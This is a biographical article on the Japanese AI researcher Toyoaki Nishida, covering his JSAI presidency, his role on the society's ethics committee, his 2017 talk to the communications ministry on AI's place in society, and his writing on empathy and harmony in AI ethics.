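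Some researchers also still regard the wider problem as open. *Unraveling the Old-yet-new Problem of Common Ground Using Cutting-edge Technology* (September 2025), an article from the research laboratories of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, says that common ground between computers and people has still to be built and that many facets of the concept remain unexplained. The article is old for this field and describes one of NTT's own research goals, so it offers modest support for Nishida. A lack of common ground now better explains why a capable system misunderstands a particular person in a particular place than why AI cannot converse.

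## Society offices, the ethics committee and public statements on AI

### President of the JSAI

Nishida became president of the JSAI on 10 June 2010, the second day of its annual conference in Nagasaki. According to the JSAI's *平成22年度事業報告書*, its annual report for fiscal 2010, the board accepted the officer election results in April, and the general meeting unanimously approved the new officers in June. He had been a director under his predecessor, Koichi Hori, and was probably a vice president, because his name comes directly after Hori's in the report, which lists all but the most senior officers in Japanese alphabetical order.

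The post was unpaid and part-time. The society had three full-time employees, and its directors ran the conference, the journal and most other activities through committees. Nishida's assigned duty was general oversight (総括), so other people did much of the society's work in these two years. His greeting to members opened the *Journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence*, Vol. 25 No. 4 (2010).

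AI was not yet booming in Japan, and the society's regular membership fell from 2,573 to 2,488 over his two fiscal years. Attendance at the annual conference was steady, with 646 people in 2010 and 641 in 2011. The society had started a separate international symposium the year before he took office, according to its report for fiscal 2009, the *平成21年度事業報告書*. Participation rose from 79 that year to 169 in 2010, then dropped to 110 in 2011, when the symposium moved from Tokyo to Takamatsu.

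The society's finances worsened in his second year. The JSAI's *第27回通常総会資料* (2012), the papers for its general meeting that June, lists a deficit of 7.9 million yen for fiscal 2011, up from 0.2 million the year before. Income from publication charges and reprints had fallen by more than half. But about 3.4 million yen of the deficit was extra spending on international work and on revitalising the society, for which it had built up reserves. The society had net assets of almost 97 million yen, so it could afford deficits of this size for a while.

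Nishida chaired all nineteen board meetings from July 2010 to March 2012, and the general meeting of June 2011. He also led the committees that selected candidates for the next year's offices. In December 2010 his board approved a proposal to turn the society into a general incorporated association (一般社団法人), following a reform of the law on non-profit bodies. The society drafted new articles of association during his second year and planned to make the change in April 2013, after his term.

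The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 came nine months into his presidency. The society called off a seminar later that month, and several of its special interest groups cancelled or postponed meetings. Its next annual conference was due to open on 1 June in Morioka, the capital of Iwate, one of the worst-hit prefectures, and for a time it was doubtful whether it could go ahead. In April the board agreed to waive the fees of members affected by the disaster, and on 13 May it confirmed that the conference would take place.

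The programme in Morioka included four emergency sessions. Nishida coordinated a panel called 大震災と向き合う ("Facing the Great Earthquake") with Toshiyuki Masamura of Tohoku University, Takashi Ogata of Iwate Prefectural University and Itsuki Noda of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The journal published the discussion in September. The other sessions were about IT support in Iwate, the contribution of science to reconstruction, and a shared information portal.

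This panel is the part of the society's response most clearly Nishida's own. The board decided to waive fees and to go to Morioka, and he oversaw those decisions. The society later gave two earthquake projects silver prizes for innovation in the field. One used language technology to help people find out whether others were safe, and the other showed which roads vehicles had been able to use. Takahira Yamaguchi, a vice president, chaired the committee that chose the winners.

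The society also celebrated its 25th anniversary in fiscal 2011. It devoted the November issue of its journal to the past 25 years and the society's future, and ten of its special interest groups held a three-day joint meeting at Keio University in December, with 71 presentations. Nishida presided over the society that year, but the meeting was mainly the work of the organising committees, including Akihiro Yamamoto's committee for the special interest groups.

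He also represented Japanese AI abroad. In November 2011 he gave an invited talk on AI research in Japan at a JSAI-supported conference in Taiwan, and in 2012 he wrote the prologue to an *AI Magazine* series on Japanese work. The society gave him its achievement award in June 2013, a year after he stepped down as president. Hori had received the same award a year after his presidency, so Nishida may have received it as much for holding the office as for anything particular he did in it.

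### Other offices

Nishida has been an associate member of the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists and advises the government. He became a fellow of the Information Processing Society of Japan in 2006 and of the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers in 2012, the latter for his research on knowledge communication.

He has also been an associate editor of *AI & Society*, an international journal on the social aspects of AI. Between 2005 and 2010 he co-wrote six short overview articles for the journal, five of them on social intelligence design, and it published several of his laboratory's papers on robots and agents.

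### The ethics committee

The JSAI set up its ethics committee in 2014, two years after Nishida's presidency. In a short set of slides, *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), the JSAI ethics committee (2016) said it wanted to clarify AI's good and bad effects on society and discuss them with the public. It also worried that, amid the AI boom, someone outside the field might issue a hasty set of "three laws of AI", or that politicians and marketing departments might use the subject for their own ends. The committee concluded that researchers needed to speak for themselves, and chose to begin with a code of ethics for their own conduct.

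The ethics committee had nine members in 2016. Besides Nishida, the academics were Hori, Yutaka Matsuo, Arisa Ema, Hiromitsu Hattori and Hideaki Takeda, Nishida's co-author from the Nara years. The others were the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase, the science writer Katsue Nagakura and Makoto Shiono of a management consultancy. Nishida was involved by May 2015, when he and six of these colleagues published an article on the committee's work. He was probably still a member on 24 May 2017, when he took part in its public discussion, but the exact dates of his membership are uncertain.

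The committee published a draft code on 7 June 2016, the day after presenting it at the annual conference. The philosopher Syun Tutiya (2016) commented on it there in *「人工知能の倫理」?* ("'The Ethics of AI'?"). He argued that AI researchers should not yet be discussing the ethics of AI, because they had not decided what responsibility they bore for their results and were only one element in a society that contains AI. He supported having a code, which he compared to the Hippocratic oath, because he thought researchers needed to declare that they were not a cult. But he found overlaps and confusion in the draft, and wanted a clause obliging members to follow the code and make others follow it. He also advised the society not to promise what it could not do.

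On 28 February 2017, the JSAI announced that its board had approved the final version, the Ethical Guidelines. Eight of the nine articles concern the conduct of researchers, including fairness, security, respect for privacy and accountability. The ninth applies the guidelines to AI itself, which must follow them in the same way as JSAI members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". According to the JSAI's English account of the 2017 discussion, Matsuo, the committee's chair, explained that the technology for this did not yet exist. He described the text as a revision of the 2016 draft after comments from the society's editorial board and directors, and named no individual drafters. Nishida deserves a share of the credit as a committee member, but there is no basis for calling him the author. The ninth article seems a less distant prospect now that companies train AI systems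 to follow written principles, though it does not specify who is responsible when a system breaks them.

About half the audience in 2017 came from outside the society. Nishida sat on the panel with Danit Gal, who represented an ethics initiative of the IEEE, the international engineering association. The panel compared the two organisations' documents and agreed that the organisations should keep working together (JSAI, 2017, in Japanese).

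The committee has remained active. The JSAI's list of committee news includes a message on large generative models in April 2023 and recommendations for the society's fortieth anniversary on 13 June 2026. The list gives no author for either, and nothing else connects Nishida with them.

### The 2017 talk to the communications ministry

Nishida gave his fullest public account of AI on 19 October 2017, to a council of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that was preparing guidelines for AI. His slides, *選択肢としての人工知能* (2017) ("AI as an Option"), begin with a history of the field. He thought that people could disagree about AI but still needed a shared understanding of its potential, prospects and effects on society. This is close to his idea of common ground, applied to public debate.

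He defined the AI of the time as a machine that learns "schemas", or mental models of situations, by imitation and then carries them out by itself. Someone with a restaurant schema, for example, expects a menu before the food and a bill after it. Nishida thought that people use schemas to recognise the situation they are in, and that AI had begun to acquire and use them too. He described deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as imitation based on statistics from data.

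The definition is useful because it explains why a system can behave sensibly without anyone having written the rules, but it was incomplete even in 2017. Nishida's own chart of recent advances includes DQN, a program that learned to play video games by trial and error rather than by imitating a person. Developers of today's language models use both methods. They first train a model to imitate human writing by predicting it, then reward it for succeeding at tasks, which can enable it to outperform the people it learned from.

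Nishida placed AI in a longer history of machines, which he had divided into seven levels in a finance magazine the year before:

| Level | Machine | Nishida's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driven by natural forces | The main kind before the Industrial Revolution |
| 2 | Mechanical | Great power from coal and petrol, from the late 18th century |
| 3 | Electrical | Fairly complex automatic control, from the late 19th century |
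| 4 | Computer-controlled | Cheap control that can be used everywhere, from the late 20th century |
| 5 | Intelligent, with perception | Perceives, moves and learns; began to spread in the 21st century |
| 6 | Autonomous | Acquires value judgements by imitation and carries out a mission given to it |
| 7 | With a mind | Has its own values and self-awareness; indistinguishable from a human |

The first four levels differ mainly in power source and control, and the last three in mental abilities. The levels may therefore not form a single scale, and level 7 may not follow from level 6 as electricity followed steam.

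Several of his judgements are now out of date. He thought AI could beat people at limited tasks but was still a long way from getting its components to work together. In 2026 a single model can read, interpret images, write programs and operate other software, and companies deploy such models as agents that pursue a goal through many steps. This is roughly level 6, to which Nishida gave no date. The agents' values come partly from imitation and partly from their developers' instructions and feedback. Level 7 is harder to assess because it combines two conditions. AI can often pass for a person in writing, but there is no accepted test for whether it is self-aware.

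He also expected quantum computing to make AI more and more powerful. The large gains since then have come from bigger models, better training methods and conventional chips. He was right that AI was starting to be creative and that truth and fakery would become mixed. He proposed a "clean information network" to deal with the fakery, but didn't explain in the slides who would run it or decide what counts as clean.

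Nishida concluded in the talk that people would have no choice but to adopt AI, although the talk's title presents it as an option. He set no deadline, so the prediction can't be proved wrong. It is already nearly true for a software company whose competitors all use AI. It is less true for individuals, although someone who refuses to use a chatbot may still have an employer or a bank that uses AI to make decisions about them.

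If AI is unavoidable, people need a way to stay in charge of a society built around it. Nishida proposed strengthening "human power" (人間力) and "social power" (社会力), terms he had used in a 2014 article. Human power is the ability to find a meaningful life and keep working towards it, together with others and within one's limits. It includes imagination, empathy, perseverance and ethics. Social power belongs to society as a whole and helps it maintain balance and order. It includes fairness, diversity, peace of mind and a sense of connection.

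Nishida wanted AI to strengthen both. He imagined each person having a digital companion, デジとも, that would protect and support them, look after their health, record what they did and negotiate on their behalf. It would also learn from its owner how to live in society. The idea resembles his "companion agents" of the same year, and AI assistants now have some of these features.

People develop perseverance and empathy partly by dealing with awkward situations themselves, so someone whose companion does all the negotiating might get worse at handling them. Whether such a companion strengthens human power would depend on which tasks its owner hands over. Nishida's definitions are too broad to settle this, and he proposed no way to measure either kind of power.

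### Catastrophic risk

Nishida's slides include a timeline of worries about AI, from *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* to a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons and the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles for developing AI safely. But when he summarised the issues himself, he connected concern about AI with widening inequality between regions, professions and generations. He also mentioned security, the burden of old systems, and changes to families, communities and the meaning of life.

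The slides contain no argument about AI escaping human control or causing human extinction, and Nishida attached no warning to level 7, where a machine would have values of its own. These omissions aren't evidence that he dismissed the danger. He called for society to govern AI and listed large-scale public discussion and decision-making among the next steps. But he focused much more on what would happen to people if AI worked and spread than on what would happen if it pursued the wrong goals.

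He often wrote for the public in these years. His pieces included a September 2016 newspaper article on how Japan, the United States and Europe were responding to ethical problems, and a 2017 essay on AI and engineering ethics. His known work on AI since 2023, such as his business course in Fukuchiyama, is more practical. He is not known to have taken a public position on extinction risk or a pause in development.

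### Ethics, empathy and harmony

Nishida's interest in ethics began before the JSAI committee. In October 2007 he gave a keynote called "Artifact Mediated Society" at a London workshop on social ethics and interactive technologies. In 2009 he contributed the chapter "Towards Robots with Good Will" to *Ethics and Robotics*, edited by Michael Nagenborg and Rafael Capurro.

Empathy became a recurring theme soon afterwards. His 2011 talk in Taiwan was subtitled "Towards Empathic Agents", and in 2013 he published "Towards Mutual Dependency between Empathy and Technology" in the anniversary volume of *AI & Society*. By the time of the ministry talk he also listed empathy among the qualities that people themselves needed to strengthen. In 2018 he, Jordi Vallverdú and three others published a preliminary study of "fake empathy" between humans and robots. Fake empathy is an ethical problem for his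 whole field, since an agent that shows concern at the right moment may be pleasant to talk to and still mislead a lonely user about what it feels.

His most direct contribution to AI ethics is "Harmonizing Artificial Intelligence for Social Good" (2020), written with Nicolas Berberich, the first author, and Shoko Suzuki for *Philosophy & Technology*. The three proposed adding harmony to a debate that had drawn mostly on Western ideas. They argued that harmony is central to East Asian cultures and well suited to designing AI for social good. By harmony they meant well-balanced relations, a broader idea than the absence of conflict. The argument fits the research area on "human-harmonized" technology that Nishida had supervised for JST.

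The case for harmony is that a list of principles is not enough to decide what to do when two of them conflict. A care robot that reports everything to a patient's family, for example, may keep the patient safer but leave them less privacy. The right balance depends on the relationships among the people involved, and the idea of harmony draws attention to those relationships.

An ideal of harmony works less well where one party has much more power than the other. A patient who dislikes the robot may keep quiet to avoid upsetting the family, and the household will seem harmonious. A right to privacy gives the patient something to appeal to, which is a good reason to keep rules like those in the JSAI guidelines alongside any such ideal. Nishida had encountered a version of this problem twenty years earlier, with minority opinions in the Public Opinion Channel.
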